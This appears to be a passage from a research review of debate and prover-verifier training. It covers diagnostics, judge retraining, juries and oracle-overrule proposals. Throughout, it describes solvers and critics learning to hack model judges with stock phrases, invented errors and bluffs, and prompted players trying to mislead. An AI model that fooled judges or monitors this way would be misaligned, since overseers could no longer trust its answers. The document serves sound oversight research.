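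The tasks and the players also differed. Arcadia chose programming, puzzle and proof questions that the solver got right in between 5% and 60% of attempts. Its main judge answered with a single word, though letting it reason changed little. The critics had no private reasoning, so they often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Kenton's team used competition mathematics and a judge that reasons. They report the frozen-critic result in one sentence, without giving figures or naming the critics.

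Neither result is strong enough to show whether training the critic is essential. A direct test would be to train one solver against a frozen critic and another against a trained critic, using the same questions, then attack both solvers with new critiques. If training the critic is essential, the solver trained against the frozen critic should have weaknesses that a new critic can find.

Arcadia also claims that success under selection is necessary, though not sufficient, for training to work. Calling it necessary looks too strong. Kenton's team argues that the main benefit of debate appears only as the two players train against each other, and a protocol with that property could do badly in a selection test and still work in training.

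### Comparing earlier and later versions

To test whether the players are still learning, a researcher can use cross-play, in which a saved version of one player faces earlier and later versions of the other. Self-play alone cannot show this, because two players who improve together keep winning the same share of games.

In a run with 100-word critiques, Kenton's team paired each version of the solver and critic with opponents from the same point in training and from 5% earlier and later. Later solvers won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics won more often against the same solver for roughly the first 25%. Neither trend was consistent after that. Accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and the team saw no clear cycling.

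Kenton's team compared only neighbouring versions, so they might have missed a slow cycle. In the hiding game, the solver moves its errors from the algebra to the arithmetic and back, and the critic follows. Each small update helps a player against its opponent's current version, so neighbouring comparisons would show steady progress for both players even though neither improved overall. The team saw progress fade instead, which counts against a fast cycle, but a slow one might produce changes too small to notice. Comparing distant versions would expose a slow cycle if, for example, the latest critic beat recent solvers but lost to much older ones. With 20 saved versions of each player, testing every solver against every critic takes 400 pairings, compared with 58 for neighbours only.

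Cross-play needs no reference answers because the judge decides who wins. Its main limitation is that a solver that gets better at fooling the judge also appears to make progress. The test is most useful together with the KL divergence from the starting model. If all versions are interchangeable and the divergence is near zero, as for Guan and Hou's prover, the players have barely changed. If the divergence is large, they learned something and then stopped.

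### Testing whether the messages matter

Players that have stopped learning may have settled into useful arguments or into noise. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019), which studies agents that invent their own signals, offers a way to tell by separating two conditions for communication. In positive signalling, a message is statistically related to what the sender observes or intends to do. In positive listening, some message makes the receiver behave differently than it does when the message is blank.

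*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, a 2020 survey, points out that a receiver may ignore even highly informative messages, and it favours measuring the causal effect of messages on what the receiver does. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) adds that positive listening, which requires messages to affect the receiver's behaviour, is a weak requirement. A judge meets it if a single odd message can change its verdict.

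In debate, the critic is signalling if the critique depends on whether the answer is right, and the judge is listening if the verdict depends on the critique. To test this, a researcher can edit finished transcripts in two ways and ask the judge again after each edit. The first edit deletes the critique, and the second swaps the critiques of two answers to the same question.

The frozen judge from the babbling example accepted 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones without a critique. When the critic wrote "catastrophic blunder" under every answer, those rates fell to 50% and 10%. Deleting the critique raises both rates by 30 points, so the critique does affect the judge's verdicts. Swapping critiques between answers changes nothing, because they are all alike. The critic is changing the verdicts without giving the judge any information about the answers, as in judge hacking. In a babbling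 equilibrium, neither edit would have any effect. If a critic names real errors, swapping critiques should make the judge accept more wrong answers, because the critiques no longer point out those answers' flaws.

A false objection can pass the exchange test if it is tailored to one solution. If a critic invents a quotation from that solution, the objection is obviously wrong when attached to a different one, so the exchange changes the verdict even though the original objection was also false. To catch this, someone has to check whether the objections are true or compare the verdicts with reference answers.

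Elasky's team ran comparisons that amount to deletion tests with reference answers. On programming questions, adding the critic's opening lowered the larger Qwen judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points and raised its acceptance of correct ones by 2, so the opening gave that judge useful information. For the small Qwen3-4B judge, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, out of 988 verdicts. These changes did not make the judge more accurate, as its error rate moved by only 0.2 points.

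Judges vary from one reading to the next, so these tests need a baseline. If an evenly split judge votes eight times per reading, its average vote on the same transcript typically differs by about 0.25 between two readings. Over 400 transcripts, the standard error of the average change is about 0.0125, which is small enough to detect a change of a few percentage points.

A substitution test separates an uninformative equilibrium from a failure to learn. The researcher replaces the critic's message with a sharper one, written by a person or a stronger model, and keeps everything else fixed. If the critic's reward rises, a better option was available and the players were not in equilibrium. If no substitute raises it, the researcher repeats the test for the solver. The test covers only the messages someone thinks to try, so finding a better message is more conclusive than failing to find one.

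### From measurements to a diagnosis

Reward, KL divergence, cross-play and the message tests work without reference answers. They can show that the players are changing and that the judge responds to them, but usually not whether a rising reward comes from better answers or better persuasion, or whether a falling reward comes from real objections or bluffs.

Other signs that can be checked without knowing the correct answers are suggestive at best. In the solver-only runs by Kenton's team, the judge's replies became much shorter as hacking spread. But with the weakened judge, replies shortened under every protocol, including the one that best preserved accuracy.

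Experts can check a sample of answers to estimate how often the judge accepts wrong ones, but the sample may need to be larger than expected. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 wrong answers, so if the solver is right 90% of the time, experts would need to check about 960 answers. Planting errors takes less work, but planted errors may lack the tricks that the solver has learned.

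The table lists the patterns to expect. Real runs can combine several of them, for instance when both players exploit the judge at once.

| Solver's reward | Accuracy (needs answers) | Judge's errors (need answers) | KL divergence | Effect of messages | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps with the share of invalid outputs | Unreliable | Unreliable | Any | Any | Logging or formatting fault |
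| Rises | Rises | Steady or falling | Grows | Deleting critiques makes verdicts less accurate | Debate is working |
| Rises | Levels off or falls | More wrong answers accepted | Grows | Deleting stock phrases from solutions lowers acceptance | Solver is hacking the judge |
| Falls | May rise, then stalls | More correct answers rejected | Grows | Deleting critiques raises acceptance; exchanging stock critiques changes little | Critic is hacking the judge |
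| Steady | Steady | Same with or without messages | No longer changing | None, and substitutes help neither player | Uninformative equilibrium |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Near zero | A better substitute would earn more | Failure to learn |
| Swings | Steady or swings | Swing | Keeps changing | Varies between versions | Cycling |
| Steady and high | Steady and high | Few | Near zero | Small | Little left to learn |

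## Changes to the game and the judge

Diagnosing a degenerate strategy helps developers decide whether to change the order of turns, the rewards, the judge, or the way they train the players. Researchers have tried few of these changes in training runs. Word limits on critiques have the best support so far. The table lists the other main ideas.

| Part | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | The solver rebuts the critique | Tested in training; helped only a weakened judge |
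| Turns | Both players write closing statements at once | Proposed for solver–critic training |
| Rewards | A penalty for spurious critiques | Only proposed |
| Rewards | Draws | Tested in preliminary training runs; no benefit |
| Judge | Retraining during the run | Tested in image games and prover–verifier games |
| Solver | A separate model explains the answer | Tested in training with reference answers |
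| Judge | People instead of models | Tested without training |
| Judge | Juries | Tested without training |
| Oracle | The critic may overrule a few of its answers | Only proposed |
| Prover and estimator | Training in stages | Only proposed |

### Rebuttals and closing statements

In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, adding a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge but not with the standard one. The team had expected a rebuttal to matter most when the judge cannot solve the problem alone and must rely on the players. The standard judge's verdicts were already reliable without it.

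The critic trained with the weakened judge won mainly by bluffing. In a rebuttal, a solver can expose a made-up quotation by pointing to what the solver actually wrote. Untrained critics have had less chance to learn such bluffs, which may be why *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that removing rebuttals hardly changed the judge's macro-F1. The post does not use that result as evidence about rebuttals in training.

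Adding a rebuttal also leaves less training for the solver's first answer, which is the only part Kenton's team keeps. They trained one randomly chosen turn of each debate. If each turn is equally likely to be chosen, adding a third turn reduces the first answer's share of the batch from a half to a third.

Wells's team suggested simultaneous closing statements after its critic learned to save its attack for the last turn. Neither player would see the other's statement before writing its own, so the critic couldn't tailor its closing to the solver's. But the critic could still make a new accusation that the solver would have no turn left to answer. Banning new objections in closing statements would prevent this. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used a similar rule in debates about detective stories, where the last speeches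 could reinterpret evidence but not add any. They relied on prompts to enforce it. In training, where rewards override prompts, the rule would need to be enforced with a penalty.

### Penalties and draws

The other suggestion from Wells's team is to penalize the critic heavily if the solver can show that a critique is spurious. Whether this works depends on who decides what counts as spurious. Suppose that inventing an error in a correct solution earns the critic 0.5, and conceding earns 0.1. If the solver exposes half of the inventions, the penalty has to exceed 0.8 to make conceding the better choice. Suppose also that naming a real error earns 0.9, and staying silent about it earns 0.3. If the judge wrongly calls a fifth of the real objections spurious, the penalty has to stay below 3, or the critic will stop raising them.

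The solver will then learn to make real objections look spurious. If it succeeds 80% of the time, the upper limit drops to 0.75, below the lower limit, so no fine works. A fine that depends on the judge's opinion therefore gives the solver another verdict to exploit. It would be safer to fine only what a program can check, such as a quotation that does not appear in the solution.

Kenton's team tried the gentler change of allowing draws, which might let a critic concede without losing outright. In preliminary runs, this did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. The team gives no figures and does not describe how it scored a draw.

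### Players with instructions to mislead

Changes to the game matter less if its rewards can already correct players that start out dishonest. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the solver to give wrong final answers. Early in training, it drew conclusions that its own working did not support, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally. Its peak accuracy was close to that of ordinary runs.

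This recovery also happened without a critic, so much of it came from rewarding the solver for accepted answers. Against the weakened judge, the solver-only run spent about 20% of training learning to disregard the instruction. It then began to hack the judge, which the ordinary solver-only run had started doing earlier. Debate delayed the hacking but was not needed to make the solver try to answer correctly.

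In some runs against the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to mislead, and it was still inventing errors late in training. The reward penalizes a critic for getting wrong answers accepted but not for getting correct ones rejected. In both roles, training overrode the instruction where following it reduced the reward.

Kenton's team calls this a relatively mild test. A model prompted to give wrong answers can stop as soon as they are no longer rewarded. The team leaves to future work models that have learned to deceive, which might behave well during training for strategic reasons.

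### Retraining the judge

A frozen judge keeps its errors, so an obvious remedy is to continue training it. A developer would periodically collect recent debates, have experts mark a sample of the answers as right or wrong, and fine-tune the judge on those labeled debates. If debaters now use the phrase "confirmed by two independent methods" to defend both right and wrong answers, the judge can learn to ignore it.

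The sample will lag behind the solver. Suppose experts check 500 answers and find 150 wrong. A trick that appears in 1% of wrong answers will be missing from the sample 22% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁰), and otherwise it will usually appear only a few times. By the time the judge has enough examples to learn from, the trick will have spread and the solver will have been earning reward for it.

Retraining can also bring old errors back. If each training sample contains only the current tricks, the judge may lose its resistance to earlier ones, and the solver can return to them. To guard against this, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train each new judge on material from every earlier round and give each round twice the weight of the one before. This only slows the forgetting, because after five further rounds the earliest material makes up 1/63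 of the mix.

A retrained judge also learns the errors of the people who label its examples. Liu and colleagues asked 369 people to read one debate each and name the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or early claims meant to anchor the reader. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, because the team kept only manipulations that had changed at least one model judge's verdict. But training rewards a solver for finding manipulations that work.

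Some evidence suggests that a well-trained judge makes the opponent less important. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a follow-up to the 2018 pixel experiment, agents choose at random from their best-scoring moves, and a stricter cut-off stands in for a more capable agent. Against a frozen judge, results with a lone adviser got worse as the agents became more capable, while results with debate stayed steady. But debate did only slightly better than averaging the judge's verdicts over random sets of pixels. When the judge also trained on the agents' current play, debate was only about as effective as a lone adviser. These results come from a small image game and may not carry over to judges who have to follow an argument.

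Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than a continually updated reward model to keep working as models improve, because debate uses the trained model's own abilities to help the judge. They kept the judge frozen in every run, so they have not compared the two approaches. A developer could use both.

### The price of checkable answers

Prover–verifier games have always trained the judge, but they can have a different drawback, which is lower accuracy. The first games, by Anil's team, used yes-or-no questions. *Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) used school mathematics, and the prover had to find an answer and also write a proof that a weaker verifier could check. According to Kim and Lee, the resulting model got 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner's team called this loss the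 legibility tax.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver with reference answers and freeze it. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the solver's answer. Half of the time, the translator instead sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one, which gives the verifier practice in spotting false proofs.

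The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed, from 57.0% for the solver to 56.9% after translation. A prover trained in Kim and Lee's version of the older game reached only 22.3%. The difference probably overstates the benefit of separation, because that prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge this may have been another main cause of the tax. They did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

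Debate training cannot simply copy this design, because Kim and Lee use reference answers to train the solver, the translator and the verifier. In debate, the solver's only training signal for correctness is the judge's verdict, so even if another model did the arguing, the solver's reward would still depend on that argument. The theory has a similar limit. Kim and Lee prove that every equilibrium with the verifier as leader has a faithful translator and a verifier that makes no mistakes, but the proof assumes that a perfect verifier is available. Hammond and Adam-Day identified the same assumption in earlier work.

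### People and models as judges

Instead of retraining a model judge, a developer could use human judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate, but weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings. The team tested five proprietary models without planting any beliefs in them, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

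Carro's team suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so most had little to learn from the debates. When the team planted a false belief, debate rarely removed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, and its accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

People would still give a weak training signal. After a debate, they were right 57.6% of the time. If they were equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, they would accept correct answers only 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones. People are also expensive. A training run of 100 steps, with the 512 debates per step that Wells's team used, needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $230,000 at the $4.50 that Liu's team paid for each judgement. People are therefore more likely to check a sample of debates, or to supply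 labels for a model judge, than to decide every debate.

### Juries and shared errors

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as described by Carro and colleagues, argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors in judging could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also warn that a larger jury does not help when its members share a bias.

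A simple model shows how much a jury's accuracy depends on its members making independent errors. If seven jurors are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right 87% of the time. Now suppose they share a weakness. On 80% of questions each juror has an 80% chance of being right, but on the other 20% a misleading argument lowers this to 30%. Each juror is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, and adding jurors brings almost no further gain.

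Training makes this worse, because the players can learn to use the misleading argument more often. If it appears in 60% of debates, a single juror is right 50% of the time and the jury of seven 46%. In the debates where it appears, a single juror is right 30% of the time and the jury's majority 13%, so a player who exploits a weakness the jurors share wins more reliably against the jury than against one juror.

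Diversity helps if the judges have different weaknesses, since one trick then affects only one vote. Suppose each of seven model judges accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time, or 70% of the time if the answer contains a phrase that only this judge overrates. A solver that learns one phrase raises the chance that a majority accepts a wrong answer from 3% to 7%. A solver that learns all seven raises it to 87%. If the reward is the average vote, each phrase adds 7 percentage points on its own, so the solver can learn them one at a time. Diversity would therefore delay this kind of hacking but might not prevent it.

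How a panel combines its judgements also matters. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that when a panel of models is polled in the standard way, a single corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. Yes-or-no votes limit this bias, so that one judge in a panel of seven can shift the average by at most a seventh.

Carro's team tested panels directly, but without training the debaters. The accuracy of human panels rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it with majority voting, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Most of this gain came from reading the debate. Individuals in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time afterwards, so majority voting added about 1 point, confidence weighting added about 4, and discussion among panel members added nothing.

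Panels of models were not significantly more accurate after the debate than before it, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The experiment's design made this result likely for panels that voted. These panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and the team gave the majority a true belief in half of the panels and a false belief in the other half. If a judge with a true belief is right as often as a judge with a false belief is wrong, then one kind of panel is right as often as the other is wrong, and voting is right exactly half of the time at any panel size. Votes by three judges were right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it. The experiment therefore supports the warning about shared errors, but it could hardly have shown independent errors cancelling out.

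During discussion in panels of three copies of one model, judges who alone held the correct view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong view corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone correct judges gave up their view 18.7% of the time and lone wrong judges corrected theirs 25.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member diverse panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but their accuracy before the debate was already 61.3%. The diverse judges also had different personas, so the team cannot tell whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped. The team did not test voting by diverse panels, the case that matters most for the jury argument.

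### Letting the critic overrule the oracle

A jury is meant to reduce human error. In a post for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Hilton and Irving propose a debate that should stay safe despite some human error. They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones.

The solver argues that a statement is true and the critic argues against it, with human answers settling the simplest questions. Before the debate, the critic chooses a rule *R* that marks certain questions. Whenever one of these comes up, the critic may replace the human answer with any answer it likes. The rule may mark only a small share of questions:

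P(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ.

If people are wrong on no more than this share of questions, the critic can mark every question they get wrong and correct the answers. But it can also falsify correct answers. With unlimited computing power on both sides, the solver wins only if it has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size. An argument that depends on one human answer loses, because the critic can falsify that answer. A solver with many separate lines of support can still win if the critic cannot undermine them all within its limit.

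How much this limits the critic depends on which questions the fraction refers to. One choice for μ is the questions people normally meet. If there are a million of these, all equally common, and ε is 1%, the critic may mark 10,000 of them. If trained debaters only ask people 5,000 unusual questions, the critic can mark them all, and the solver cannot win even with a true claim. A commenter on the post raised a similar case, in which the dispute is whether one particular computer program ever stops running. Only a tiny share of all questions about programs bears on that dispute, so the critic could overrule every relevant answer.

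The other choice is the questions that trained debaters ask. This keeps the critic's allowance meaningful, but it makes the assumption much harder to believe, because training rewards debaters for steering towards questions that people get wrong. An error rate measured before training would not show how often people err on the questions asked afterwards.

Even with a suitable μ, the critic would have to write down an enormous rule in advance. The post suggests instead saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking it, afresh each time, whether it would mark a given question. Sampling questions from μ would show whether the copy marks too many. The copy would still need to have thought through much of the debate beforehand, a problem the post does not solve.

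It is also unclear how to choose ε. When a commenter asked how to measure it without knowing the right answers, someone suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample. Another option was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then reduce it a little. That finds the largest ε that still allows useful work, which may be smaller than the actual rate of human error.

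### Training prover and estimator in stages

For prover–estimator debate, the immediate problem is getting the players to learn at all. After their run failed, Guan and Hou planned to fix one component at a time, but they have not carried out the plan.

They would begin by training the oracle on simple claims that a program can verify, such as whether a quotation appears in a passage. They would wait until the oracle's labels were stable before collecting subclaims from a prompted, untrained prover. They would then measure how well these subclaims fit the claims above them and keep a clean subset. They suggest two measures of fit, the similarity between numerical representations of the texts and a test of whether one text follows from the other. The similarity measure could mislead, since an irrelevant subclaim about the same characters and events would score well.

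They would then train the estimator on the clean subset, before any debate, until its Brier score on new subclaims improved and varied less. An estimator that gives every subclaim the same well-calibrated probability could pass this test, so the test should also measure resolution.

With the estimator frozen, they would train the prover and compare free text with fixed types of subclaim, such as "quote evidence" or "contradiction". This would test whether the prover can learn when its opponent does not change, which was unclear after their first run. The prover's reward could rise without the prover becoming honest, because it could learn to pick the subclaims on which a calibrated estimator happens to be wrong.

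Joint training would resume only after this, with many estimator updates for each prover update, a lower learning rate for the prover and a stricter KL penalty. The extra estimator updates make sense, but the prover hardly changed in the first run, and a lower learning rate and a stricter penalty would both limit its changes further. Guan and Hou would do better to first find settings that let the prover learn at all.

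The plan also does not restore the original protocol's bets or its fixed rule for deriving each claim from its subclaims. Fixed types of subclaim might make such a rule easier to write. But without the bets, even successful joint training would still not test the game the theorems describe.

The last stage would test obfuscation, using deep debates with hidden flaws and some branches that are much harder to check than others. Guan and Hou would measure whether the debate exposes the hidden flaws, as well as whether the final answers are right. An early version of the test, run on prompted models before any joint training, would give a baseline for later results.
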